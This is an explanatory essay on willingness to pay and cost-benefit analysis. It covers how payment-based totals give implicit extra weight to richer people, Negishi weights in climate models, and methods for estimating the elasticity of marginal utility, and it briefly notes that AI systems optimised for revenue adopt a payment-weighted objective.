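# Willingness to pay, the marginal utility of money and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency

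## What does willingness to pay measure, and how is it used to judge a policy?

Willingness to pay is the most money a person could give up in exchange for something without being worse off. Economists use it to measure how much people care about an outcome, whether that is getting a packet of tea or having a lower risk of cancer. Governments use it to compare policies through cost-benefit analysis, which means judging a policy by the total of its gains and losses to everyone, measured in money. Analysts estimate what people would pay for the gains from each option, subtract the costs, and look for the option with the largest net gain.

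Since 1993, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. British departments that propose significant public spending must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual on how to appraise it. But money is an awkward unit for measuring costs and benefits, because a dollar usually matters less to a richer person. Economists have argued about the implications for well over a century.

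The question now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that serve many people. Those people's wishes will sometimes compete, for scarce computing time or for the developers' attention, and the developers need some rule for how much each person counts. Markets already use one such rule, which is payment. Private firms supply a good when what consumers will pay for it exceeds the cost of producing it, as the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), explains in the theory appendix to its guidelines for economic analysis. A developer who keeps improving whatever brings in the most revenue is following the same rule, whether or not anyone chose it on ethical grounds. The AI system then has a payment-weighted target, which is an objective in which a person's wishes count in proportion to what they pay or would pay.

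### The price of tea and the worth of tea

People often pay much less for a good than they would be willing to pay. The standard example, from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, is a man who buys tea for his household at 2 shillings a pound. He would pay 20 shillings for the first pound rather than go without tea for the year. A second pound is worth 14 shillings to him, and the next five are worth 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. He therefore buys seven pounds, paying 14 shillings for tea that is worth at least 59 shillings to him. The 45-shilling difference between what he would have paid and what he did pay is his consumer's surplus.

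Only the seventh pound of tea is worth exactly its price to the buyer. The price understates the value of every earlier pound, and the understatement is worst for cheap necessities. Marshall's examples of goods with a very large surplus are matches, salt, a penny newspaper and a postage stamp. A household may spend far more on tea than on salt and still suffer more from losing the salt. Spending records don't show this, so cost-benefit analysts try to estimate the 59 shillings the buyer would have been willing to pay for the tea, rather than just counting the 14 shillings spent.

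A second measure, willingness to accept, is the least money a person would take to give something up or go without it. According to the benefits chapter of EPA (2024), the baseline for willingness to pay is the person's situation without the improvement, while the baseline for willingness to accept is the situation with it. Economists generally expect the two amounts to be close when they are small relative to the household's wealth and the person could easily buy a substitute, as with a bus ticket.

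Without those conditions, the two measures can differ greatly. Someone with $3,000 and no credit cannot pay more than $3,000 for the use of the only clean well in the district, but if they already had the well, they might refuse $30,000 to give it up. Which measure an analyst should use depends partly on who has a right to the thing in the first place. EPA acknowledges this link to property rights, then uses "willingness to pay" as a label for both measures, which keeps the text simple but may make readers forget that the analyst has to choose between them.

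### Valuing things that nobody sells

EPA values things that have no market price, such as clean air or a quiet street, in three steps. Analysts first list the effects a policy would have, compared with what would happen without it. They then quantify those effects, for instance by using the tonnes of a pollutant emitted to estimate its concentration in the air, and that concentration to estimate the number of asthma cases. Finally, they put a money value on each case.

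For that last step, the UK government tells its officials to start with market prices, excluding taxes and subsidies, and to use other evidence when there is no price or the price is misleading. The next best evidence is usually what people do. Houses near green space sell for more than similar houses far from it, so analysts can use the difference to estimate what buyers pay for the greenery (hedonic pricing). Visitors to a free country park spend time and petrol getting there, which they presumably would not do if the visit were worth less to them than the time and petrol.

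Where evidence from behaviour is lacking, researchers use surveys of stated preferences, in which they describe a good and ask people what they would be willing to pay for it. The UK government regards the answers as often biased or inconsistent, and wants surveys used only where no robust evidence from behaviour is available. Sometimes no such evidence can exist. A person may care that a species survives in a place they will never visit, for example, and that concern doesn't affect house prices or travel costs. For values of this kind, surveys are the only method that EPA lists as commonly used.

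Both kinds of evidence depend on people's means, because house prices reflect what buyers could afford and an honest survey answer is an amount the respondent could pay. In *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson count this among the limitations of the conventional method. They also credit the method with treating each person as the best judge of their own wellbeing, so that analysts do not impose their own tastes, and with putting very different effects on one scale.

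To estimate a policy's total benefit, analysts typically estimate its value to an average person and multiply by the number of people affected. Suppose a council could turn a disused goods yard into a park for £60,000 a year, and the average household nearby would pay £40 a year for it. With 2,000 households, the benefit is £80,000 a year, so the park passes by £20,000. It would pass by the same margin if a tenth of the households valued it at £400 and the rest at nothing.

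The OECD manual *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an even simpler example, in which one person gains 200 euros from a project and another loses 100. The project counts as worthwhile because the total is +100 euros. In conventional practice, the analyst gives every euro a weight of one, without asking which of the two people is poor.

Few governments base their decisions on the total alone. The UK government forbids its officials to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, since effects that nobody can price, such as those on national security, may matter more. But the choice of what to include in the total still matters a great deal in practice. EPA's 2024 guidelines warn that any effect analysts don't quantify ends up with a weight of zero in the benefits.

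In January 2026, EPA was giving up its long-standing practice of calculating the money value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). In a proposal from the same period to relax controls on commercial sterilisation plants, the agency estimated the industry's savings but declined to quantify the harm from more exposure to ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The 2024 guidelines therefore explain the method well but are no longer a reliable guide to what the agency does.

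### Why almost every policy has losers

The man in Marshall's example values the tea he buys more than the money he pays for it, and the grocer values the money more than the tea. If the sale harms no third party, it is a Pareto improvement (named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto), a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The idea appeals to economists because, with no losers, they don't have to judge whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss.

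Public policy hardly ever meets this standard. Environmental rules, as the OECD observes, deliberately favour the victims of pollution over the polluters. London's congestion charge, introduced in February 2003, made motorists pay to enter the centre at peak hours on weekdays, and the authorities put the revenue into buses. Bus passengers who got a faster and more frequent service gained, while drivers who still had to drive and valued the quicker journey at less than the charge lost. The scheme exempted some residents and occupations or gave them a discount, which reduced the number of losers but also meant that exempt drivers went on treating the road as free.

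A change fails the Pareto test if it leaves even one person among millions worse off. In principle, a government could make the change pass by using the winners' gains to compensate every loser in full. But it would need to know how much each person had lost, and the losers, who know this best, would have a reason to exaggerate. A government that waited for true Pareto improvements would pass very few laws, and it would also repeal very few, because even a bad law usually benefits someone.

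Cost-benefit analysts therefore rely on a weaker standard, the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually compensate them. The OECD's project passes because the first person could hand over 100 euros and keep 100. If no money changes hands, the second person is 100 euros poorer.

### Utility, and what one more dollar adds to it

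To say how much that loss matters, we need a way to talk about wellbeing itself. Economists use the word "utility" for this, in two senses that are easy to confuse.

An ordinal utility function only ranks options. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, an economist can assign the drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1. Both lists put the drinks in the right order, and the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. A cardinal utility function also measures the size of the differences, so an economist can use it to say that Ann gains twice as much utility in moving from coffee to tea as in moving from water to coffee.

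Willingness to pay needs only the first kind. Write *u* for Ann's utility and *m* for her money. Her willingness to pay for a park is then the sum *P* that satisfies

*u*(*m* − *P*, with the park) = *u*(*m*, without the park)

and her willingness to accept going without it is the sum *A* that satisfies

*u*(*m* + *A*, without the park) = *u*(*m*, with the park).

The equals signs mean only that Ann is indifferent between the two situations, which her choices can reveal. That is much of the measure's appeal. According to EPA, nobody can observe utility or measure it cardinally, but economists can observe what people buy at various prices and incomes, infer how they rank the alternatives, and compute a sum of money from that ranking.

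The marginal utility of money is how much one more dollar adds to a person's wellbeing. The idea that it falls as a person gets richer requires cardinal utility, because it involves comparing the sizes of two gains. Saying that a dollar adds more to Ann's wellbeing than to Bob's also requires a scale for comparing the two people. Ferranna and colleagues call this interpersonal comparability, and economists disagree about whether anyone can provide such a scale.

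The idea that an extra unit of money is worth less to someone who already has more is older than the term "marginal utility". In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to explain why sensible people do not all value a gamble at its average payout. He imagined a very poor man who finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Bernoulli reasoned that the price is the same for both men, but the utility depends on each man's circumstances. As a general rule, he proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, so an extra ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with 50,000 ducats as for someone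 with 100,000.

Bernoulli knew of exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats, needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and so may value that sum more than a poorer man who is free. He also granted that one ducat means more to some people than many ducats do to others who are less rich. He set such differences of temperament aside because he was concerned with one person at different levels of wealth. The claim is safer in that form. People who use it to compare a rich person with a poor one are adding an assumption, usually that the two are otherwise much alike.

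The usual argument that the marginal utility of money falls as income rises is that people spend first on what they need most, so each further dollar goes to something they could more easily do without. In official guidance, the UK government states that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a low-income household than to a high-income one, and the EPA says that the marginal utility of income is almost never constant.

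In an earlier chapter of *Principles of Economics*, Marshall illustrated this with two clerks, one earning £100 a year and the other £300, who can walk to work or pay twopence for a ride. The poorer clerk will walk through heavier rain, and takes perhaps twenty rides a year to the richer man's hundred. The ride that each only just decides to take is worth twopence to him. An analyst who looked only at the money would record two equal benefits. Marshall held that the poorer man's benefit was greater, because twopence meant more to him.

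Alfred Marshall was willing to add up the surplus from all the tea sold in London, provided one neglected for the moment that "the same sum of money represents different amounts of pleasure to different people". He thought this usually did little harm, since most of the events that economists study affect all classes in about equal proportions. Rich and poor alike drank tea, but he warned that if one compared it with champagne or pineapples, correcting for the different value of money to different people would change the whole character of the estimate.

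## Why does willingness to pay count the rich for more?

A numerical example illustrates Marshall's warning about champagne and pineapples. Suppose Ann lives on $20,000 a year and Bob on $200,000, and a new park would add equally to the wellbeing of each. Bob will offer more for the park because giving up a dollar reduces his wellbeing by less than it would reduce Ann's. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to him as to her, he will offer about ten times as much, and an analyst who adds up the offers will record ten times as much benefit for him.

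### The weights behind an unweighted total

Write *b* for the utility that the park adds to a person's life, and *v*(*m*) for the utility they get from their money. To keep the algebra short, assume that the two simply add together. The equation for willingness to pay, *P*, then becomes

*v*(*m*) − *v*(*m* − *P*) = *b*

When *P* is small compared with *m*, every dollar of it costs the person about the same amount of utility, which is their marginal utility of money, *v*′(*m*). Giving up *P* dollars therefore costs about *P* times *v*′(*m*), and so

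*P* ≈ *b* / *v*′(*m*).

If the park is worth 6 units of utility to each person, and a dollar is worth 0.02 units to Ann and 0.002 to Bob, Ann will pay about $300 for the park and Bob will pay about $3,000.

Adding up over everyone, the total willingness to pay for a policy is roughly

*b*₁ / *v*′(*m*₁) + *b*₂ / *v*′(*m*₂) + …

An analyst who looks for the policy with the largest total willingness to pay is therefore maximising a weighted sum of people's gains in utility, in which each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of money. The analyst never chose these weights and probably thinks of the total as unweighted, since every dollar counts equally. But when a dollar matters more to some people than to others, counting dollars equally gives less weight to the utility gains of the people to whom a dollar matters more.

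How unequal the weights are depends on how fast the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. Economists usually assume that marginal utility is proportional to income to the power −η, where η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by one per cent. A person's weight is then proportional to their income to the power η. Bernoulli's rule, that an extra ducat is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, is the case where η is 1. The table shows how much more a richer person's gain in utility counts than an equal gain to a poorer person.

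| Richer person's income as a multiple of the poorer person's | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 50 | 50 | 162 | 354 |

Estimates of eta vary, and the bottom rows show how much the results depend on them. If eta were zero, a dollar would be worth the same at every income (the assumption of quasi-linear utility). If it were also worth the same to every person, total willingness to pay would measure total wellbeing.

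The same weights apply to losses. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) imagine a policy that gives a corporate attorney a $100 benefit and costs a custodial worker $90. It passes a conventional cost-benefit test by $10. But if the attorney earns ten times as much and eta is 1, the worker's loss hurts as much as a $900 loss would hurt the attorney. Acland and Greenberg think many people would find it morally repugnant to call the $10 even a rough estimate of society's gain.

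### How a small gain outbids a large one

The formula above is an approximation for small benefits. With Bernoulli's rule we can work out willingness to pay exactly, because utility from money is then the natural logarithm of income. The equation becomes ln *m* − ln(*m* − *P*) = *b*, which gives

*P* = *m*(1 − *e*^(−*b*)).

The bracket depends only on the size of the benefit, so everyone would give up the same share of income for the same gain in utility. For a benefit of 0.05, that share is 4.9 per cent.

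Suppose a council can afford either a bus stop near Ann's flat or a smoother road to Bob's marina, but not both. The bus stop would give Ann a benefit of 0.05, and she would pay up to about $975 for it. The road would give Bob a benefit of 0.01, but he would pay up to about $1,990. If the council goes by willingness to pay, it builds the road, even though Ann would gain five times as much from the bus stop. Bob would outbid her even if his gain were only a tenth of hers.

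Asking about willingness to accept would not help Ann, because she would want about $1,025 to go without the bus stop and Bob would want about $2,010 to go without the road.

These calculations assume that money affects everyone's utility in the same way, and nobody can check that directly. In Acland and Greenberg's example, two people have the same income, tastes and willingness to pay for a fly-fishing trip, but one may enjoy it more because they are easier to please. So we can't be sure that Bob gains less than Ann. But the tilt would disappear on average only if rich people got more out of a dollar than poor people would at the same income, by just enough to make up for having more dollars. Economists who refuse to compare people's wellbeing can avoid the question, but then they can't present total willingness to pay as a measure of society's wellbeing.

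### The weights implicit in a market

Markets apply the same weights. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys what they like best within their budget, firms maximise their profits, and supply meets demand. *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) proved that such an equilibrium exists and showed that it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income.

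Ann buys bread until the utility of one more loaf equals its price multiplied by her marginal utility of money. Dividing the utility of that loaf by her marginal utility of money therefore gives the price, and the same calculation for Bob gives the same price. Weighted this way, the last loaf is worth the same in either household, so moving it from one to the other cannot raise the weighted total. Moving it from Bob to Ann could easily raise the unweighted total, since a loaf adds more to Ann's wellbeing.

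To find the weights, Negishi started from an arbitrary set and worked out the allocation that maximised the weighted total. He then compared each person's spending with their income at the resulting prices, raising the weight of anyone who had money left over and lowering the weight of anyone who had overspent. He proved that there is some set of weights at which everyone spends exactly their income.

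Under those weights, the best distribution of income is whatever distribution people start with. Suppose Ann and Bob have logarithmic utility and a planner can divide their combined $220,000 in any way. With equal weights, the best division is $110,000 each. With Negishi's weights, which are 20,000 for Ann and 200,000 for Bob, the best division gives Ann $20,000 and Bob $200,000, which is what they already have.

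Negishi used the weights to prove a theorem and did not argue that they were fair. Climate economists later used them in integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate and calculate which emissions cuts would maximise the world's wellbeing over many decades. If such a model divides the world into regions and counts everyone's utility equally, its best plan will include very large transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

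*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) recounts that modellers saw this as a problem and used Negishi's weights to remove it. They first run the model without weights and without transfers between regions. They then run it again, weighting each region in each period by the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption in the first run. A dollar now counts the same in every region, so moving dollars from rich regions to poor ones no longer raises total weighted welfare. One group of modellers explained that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Another modeller, Manne, wrote that one could interpret the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

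Stanton's main objection is that the models inconsistently apply the falling marginal utility of money between generations but not between regions. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich. With an eta of 1, a dollar of climate damage to them therefore counts about a seventh as much as a dollar of damage today, before any other discounting. Yet a dollar of damage today counts the same in a rich region as in one with a seventh of the income.

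*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* quotes a reply from William Nordhaus, who helped to develop the RICE model. He wrote that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force. On this view, the weights are just a convenient way to simulate an efficient market in which no region makes transfers to another. That position is coherent, but modellers present the results as "optimal" policies, and Stanton thinks most people who use them probably don't know about the weights.

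Modellers also don't need Negishi weights to rule out unrealistic transfers. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight in RICE and forbids transfers. The best single global carbon price in 2025 is then about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ between regions, they are higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions over time are 21 per cent lower.

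The effect is only fifteen per cent, even though the weights differ so much between rich and poor regions, because the weights shrink a poor region's costs of cutting emissions as well as its climate damage. They therefore change the best single price only to the extent that rich and poor regions prefer different prices. Lang proves that equal weights raise the best price if and only if poorer countries prefer a higher one. In RICE they do, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damage from extra emissions and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. If poor countries had more to lose from carbon pricing than from climate change, equal weights would lower the price.

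Negishi weights don't make the analysis neutral about inequality either, because climate change and climate policy make some regions richer and others poorer. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) argues that different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution, justify different sets of weights. Keeping climate policy separate from global inequality therefore doesn't lead to a single efficient policy. The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept raises the same issue of who has a right to what.

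### When the highest bidder gains the most

Willingness to pay favours richer people only slightly when incomes are similar. Someone who earns 10 per cent more than a neighbour counts for 10 to 15 per cent more at the values of eta in the table, and differences in how much the two want a park will usually outweigh that. A council choosing between two parks for the same street can therefore use willingness to pay without worrying much about income.

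People's tastes may differ more than their incomes. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), Weitzman worked out how much more they must differ for the market to distribute a scarce good better than equal rations. In his model, a government has a fixed supply of the good and can either sell it at the market price or give everyone the same ration. Each person's demand depends on their need for the good and their marginal utility of money, which he assumes are unrelated. The ideal share for each person is what they would buy if everyone had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because they ignore differences in need, and the market misses it because richer people buy more.

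Weitzman measures each error by its average square. The market's advantage over rationing is then the variance in demand that comes from need minus the variance that comes from income, so the market does better when need explains more than half of the variation in purchases. Suppose the variance in purchases is 16 among people with the same income. If it is 25 in the whole population, need explains 64 per cent of it and the market does better. If it is 36, need explains only 44 per cent and equal rations do better.

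An economist can estimate both variances from sales and income data without measuring anyone's utility. But the result concerns only who gets the good. Weitzman leaves out what happens to the money from the sales, and warns that this might be the most important consideration. A government that sold a scarce medicine to the rich and gave the proceeds to the poor might do more for the poor than one that handed out equal doses.

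For some goods, the people willing to pay the most may be worse off than average. Severely disabled people, for example, may pay more for care than much richer healthy people because they need it so much more. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) gives disability care and childcare as markets where this pattern is likely, and housing and education as markets where high bids are more likely to come from the rich. These are expectations rather than measured results. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) includes a model in which willingness to pay rises with both taste and income, so the higher bidders can have the greater need for money only if differences in taste explain enough of the difference in bids. Even then, a rich disabled person will outbid a poor one who needs the same care.

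### How much willingness to pay reveals about wellbeing

If willingness to pay sometimes tracks wellbeing and sometimes income, it would help to know how inaccurate it can be as a measure of wellbeing. In *Willingness to Pay* (2021), the legal scholar Bar-Gill argues that the only reason for anyone who cares about wellbeing to use the measure is that we can't observe utility directly and willingness to pay provides some information about it. He therefore tries to quantify how much information it provides.

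He imagines that Policy A benefits only a richer person and Policy B only a poorer one. He keeps the poorer person's gain fixed and shrinks the richer person's gain until both are willing to pay the same amount. If that happens when the richer person's gain is a quarter of the poorer person's, an analyst who goes by willingness to pay could reject a policy that would do almost four times as much good as the one chosen. The larger this factor is, the less we can infer about utility from willingness to pay.

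Bar-Gill uses logarithmic utility and American wealth data from 2016. A person at the sixtieth percentile had about $170,000, 3.4 times as much as a person at the fortieth. The richer person would pay about 3.4 times as much for the same small benefit, as the formula *P* ≈ *b* / *v*′(*m*) predicts. A person at the seventieth percentile, with about $280,000, would pay about 15 times as much for it as a person at the thirtieth, with about $19,000.

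Larger benefits make the problem worse. Bar-Gill sets subsistence at 13.5 per cent of median wealth. For a benefit as big as the difference between living on the median wealth and living at subsistence, the two factors rise to about 8 and 100. The poorer person has by then offered all their wealth above subsistence and cannot bid more, however much they would gain.

The exact figures depend heavily on Bar-Gill's assumptions. When he uses a square-root utility function, for which eta is 0.5, the factor of 15 for small benefits drops to about 3.8. His wealth figures also leave out future earnings, so a newly qualified doctor with student debts counts as poor. He says that wealth should include future income a person can borrow against, so the larger factors are probably too high in practice. Under either utility function, the factor grows as wealth becomes more unequal, so this pattern is more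 reliable than the exact figures.

### Why it matters who pays

How much this distortion matters depends on who pays for the policy. Bar-Gill contrasts better schools, which governments fund from general taxes, with compulsory safety features in cars, which buyers pay for through higher prices.

When someone else pays, a poor person's low bid is an unreliable measure of what they would gain. *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Equity* (Liscow 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can build one of two flood levees for $10 million. One would save 50 homes worth $210,000 each in a rich neighbourhood, and the other would save 100 homes worth $90,000 each in a poor one. The first levee passes the test because it would save $10.5 million of property. The second would save only $9 million and fails, though it would protect twice as many homes. Liscow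 says that FEMA has historically chosen the rich neighbourhood, partly because of its procedures for comparing benefits and costs. The poor residents would not have to give up food or rent to pay for the levee, so their inability to pay for it is irrelevant to whether it is worth building.

When people pay for a benefit themselves, their limited means are a good reason to take a low bid seriously. Suppose a new safety feature would raise Ann's utility by 0.05 but add $1,200 to the price of her car. She would pay at most $975 for it. With logarithmic utility, losing $1,200 lowers her utility by about 0.062, so a rule that made her buy the feature would leave her worse off. Losing the same amount lowers Bob's utility by only 0.006, so he would gain from the rule if the feature protected him equally well. A rule that covered only the cars rich people buy would look unfair, even though extending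 it to Ann's car would harm her.

This is also why using one average value for everybody doesn't always help the poor. Bar-Gill finds that an average works well when taxpayers fund a benefit everyone values about equally, such as a lower risk of death, because the analyst then prefers whichever policy reduces the risk most. When people pay for themselves, an average can force the poor to buy more safety than they want at that price. In his example where one person is 3.4 times as wealthy as the other, the average is 2.2 times what the poorer person would pay for a small benefit. (Bar-Gill writes 20 per cent more, but his formula gives 120 per cent more.) When the wealth ratio is 14.7, the average is 7.85 times what the poorer person would pay.

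Many policies fall in between. Parents may pay for part of a school's improvement through fees or property taxes, and carmakers may absorb some of the cost of a safety rule. An analyst therefore has to find out who will bear the cost before interpreting a low bid. Liscow and Sunstein's *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis* (2024) observes that academics have written a great deal about cost-benefit analysis in regulation, and focuses instead on government funding, where beneficiaries are less likely to pay for what they get and willingness to pay is therefore more likely to mislead.

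Bar-Gill also worries that the distortion could grow over time. If governments choose publicly funded projects by individual willingness to pay, the projects will tend to benefit the rich, and some, such as better schools or transport links, will also make the rich richer. The rich will then be willing to pay even more for the next round of projects. He does not estimate the size of this effect, and a government could offset it through taxes. Without a correction, though, willingness to pay would become a worse guide to wellbeing with each round.

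## How fast does the value of money fall, and can it be measured?

Willingness to pay gives extra weight to rich people, and how much extra depends on eta, which measures how fast the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. Economists have estimated eta from surveys, insurance, saving, income tax and bids for safety. Most of their UK estimates lie between 1.3 and 2.2, but every method needs an assumption that cannot be tested with its own data.

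### Reported life satisfaction

The most direct method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare their answers with their incomes. If every doubling of income adds the same number of points, eta is 1. If eta is 1.3, each doubling adds about 19 per cent less than the one before.

In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell applied this method to six surveys that together covered more than fifty countries, and their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The estimate for the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same households every year, was about 1.32. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the UK Treasury, notes that this estimate's confidence interval includes 1.

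The method assumes that one point on the scale stands for the same amount of wellbeing at every level and for every person. If a step from 8 to 9 stood for a bigger improvement than a step from 4 to 5, scores would level off at high incomes faster than wellbeing does, and the estimate of eta would be too high. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, defend the scale by pointing out that when people answer the question twice, their answers vary about as much at the top as at the bottom. This is weak support, because people could use an uneven scale just as consistently. The question can also be vague about time, and Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, warns that some people may be rating their present circumstances and others their whole lives.

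### Choices about risk and saving

Other economists estimate eta from people's choices. Suppose Ann could take a job that will pay either $20,000 or $200,000 a year, with an even chance of each. If her eta were 0, she would value the job as much as a guaranteed salary of $110,000, its average pay. If her eta were 1, the equivalent guaranteed salary would be about $63,000, and if it were 2, about $36,000. An economist who knows which guaranteed salary Ann considers equally good can therefore calculate her eta, provided she maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

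Groom and Maddison applied this reasoning to insurance in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (2019). Policies cost more on average than they pay out, so people insure a larger share of their wealth if a big loss would hurt them much more than the premium does. Groom and Maddison estimated eta at about 2.19 from British data on wealth and on insurance other than health and life cover. But a shortage of cash, a badly designed policy or poor information can also affect how much insurance people buy.

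Saving gives another estimate. Someone who expects to be richer later has a reason to spend more now, while a dollar still matters more to them. Interest gives them a reason to wait. If people balance the two, their spending will grow at a rate of roughly

(*r* − δ) / η

where *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which they discount future utility out of impatience. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, impatience of 1 per cent and spending that grows by 2 per cent a year, eta must be 1.5. From national figures for consumption and interest rates in the UK, Groom and Maddison got about 1.6. National totals, however, combine very different households, including some that would like to borrow and can't.

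### Income tax and bids for safety

Tax schedules may reflect a collective view of eta. Suppose a government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If eta is 1, everyone should pay the same share of their income, and if it is higher, the rich should pay a larger share. For someone who pays an average tax rate of *a* and a rate of *t* on their last pound, the implied value is

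η = ln(1 − *t*) / ln(1 − *a*).

An average tax rate of 20 per cent and a top rate of 30 per cent, for example, imply an eta of 1.6. Groom and Maddison's preferred estimate from a recent UK tax schedule is 1.515, and schedules from 1949 to 2010 give about 1.57.

Freeman and Groom value this evidence because tax schedules come from a political process rather than one person's private choices. They also warn against taking it literally, since tax schedules also reflect the need for revenue, concern about discouraging work and bargaining with interest groups. Hammitt raises a further problem with inferring eta from taxes. If politicians think helping badly-off people matters more in itself, the tax schedule will reflect that moral view as well as the marginal utility of money.

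Economists can also estimate eta from the formula for willingness to pay, *P* ≈ *b* / *v*′(*m*). If they assume that the benefit *b*, often a small reduction in the risk of dying, is the same for everyone, differences in what people will pay for it can come only from differences in their marginal utility of money. If Bob has ten times Ann's income and would pay ten times as much for the reduction, eta is 1. If he would pay only five times as much, eta is about 0.7.

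This method assumes that the benefit is equal. If Bob would get more out of a longer life because he has more money to enjoy it with, his higher bid partly reflects a larger benefit, and the estimate of eta is too high. Hammitt points out that the method is equivalent to adding up costs and benefits in units of survival instead of dollars. His earlier paper, *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (2020), showed that switching units in this way can reverse the ranking of two policies, so choosing a unit involves a judgement about whose gains to treat as equal.

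Groom and Maddison pooled UK estimates of eta from different methods and got 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61. Without the insurance estimate, the pooled figure is still about 1.51, and the differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance. Acland and Greenberg also treat measured risk aversion as evidence about eta in their meta-analysis of published estimates.

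The agreement suggests that a single number describes several kinds of behaviour fairly well. But the narrow interval accounts only for statistical error, not for the possibility that insurance, saving and tax schedules reflect something other than how much a dollar adds to wellbeing.

### Why choices cannot settle the matter

Hammitt argues that they may well do so, and that more data of the same kind would not help. He notes that an ordinal utility function only ranks options, so any other function that gives the same ranking predicts the same choices. For example, if *m* is Ann's income, ln *m* and *m* both rank a higher income above a lower one, but eta is 1 for ln *m* and 0 for *m*.

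If a function *u* predicts someone's choices, so does *f*(*u*) for any increasing function *f*. The marginal utility of money under the new function is *f*′(*u*) times *u*′, the marginal utility under *u*. Since choices don't determine *f*, they don't determine the marginal utility of money either, even for one person.

Choices about risk do not avoid this problem, even though expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes and not just on their order. Hammitt calls the inference from risk aversion to marginal utility "logically flawed". Suppose Ann is indifferent between the risky job and a certain $63,000. One explanation is that extra money adds less and less to her wellbeing, and she judges gambles by her average wellbeing. Another is that every dollar adds the same amount, whether she is rich or poor, but she dislikes gambling with her wellbeing. Ann would make the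 same choices in either case, so her choices can't show which explanation is right.

The same objection applies to evidence from saving. A person may spend about the same every year because extra money matters less to them in good years, or because they like a steady life.

The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler rule out the second explanation by adopting what Hammitt calls the Bernoulli axiom, that people are risk-neutral about wellbeing. Ann's wellbeing on $63,000 must then be halfway between her wellbeing on $20,000 and on $200,000. The function that fits her gambles then measures her wellbeing, apart from the arbitrary choice of a zero and a unit, and her eta really is 1. Broome builds the axiom into his definition of how to measure wellbeing. Adler uses it to argue that people's gambles and their direct judgements about differences in wellbeing give the same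 measure.

This axiom makes data on risk usable, but it rules out being cautious about wellbeing itself. Suppose someone is offered an even chance of a wonderful life or a wretched one, and prefers a life that seems to them exactly halfway between. Anyone who accepts the axiom has to say that the middling life is better than halfway, or that the preference is a mistake.

The axiom also makes attitudes to risk matter even when there is no risk. Ann's sister might have the same income and circumstances as Ann but be more cautious about gambles. At most incomes, a dollar must then add different amounts to their wellbeing, even if both are certain to receive it. Hammitt thinks this seems perverse.

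Instead of using gambles, economists could ask people directly whether going from $20,000 to $30,000 would improve their lives more than going from $100,000 to $150,000. Nobody can answer by making a choice, because nobody starts from both incomes at once. If people's answers are consistent enough, they can support a cardinal measure of wellbeing, but it will rest on judgement rather than observed behaviour.

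Hammitt's logic is hard to fault, and it counts most against the estimates from insurance and saving. Estimates from life satisfaction scores don't rely on choices, so their weak point is how people use the scale. The argument also doesn't make every value of eta equally plausible. An eta of zero would mean that an extra $1,000 does as much for a millionaire as for someone about to be evicted, which few people would believe even though no choice could refute it. Hammitt wants analysts to keep using weights but to admit that they chose them by judgement.

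### Comparing one person with another

Even if we knew exactly how fast the value of money falls as Ann gets richer, we wouldn't know how the value of a dollar to her compares with its value to Bob. The British economist Lionel Robbins made this objection famous in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that people can compare their own satisfactions, but that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

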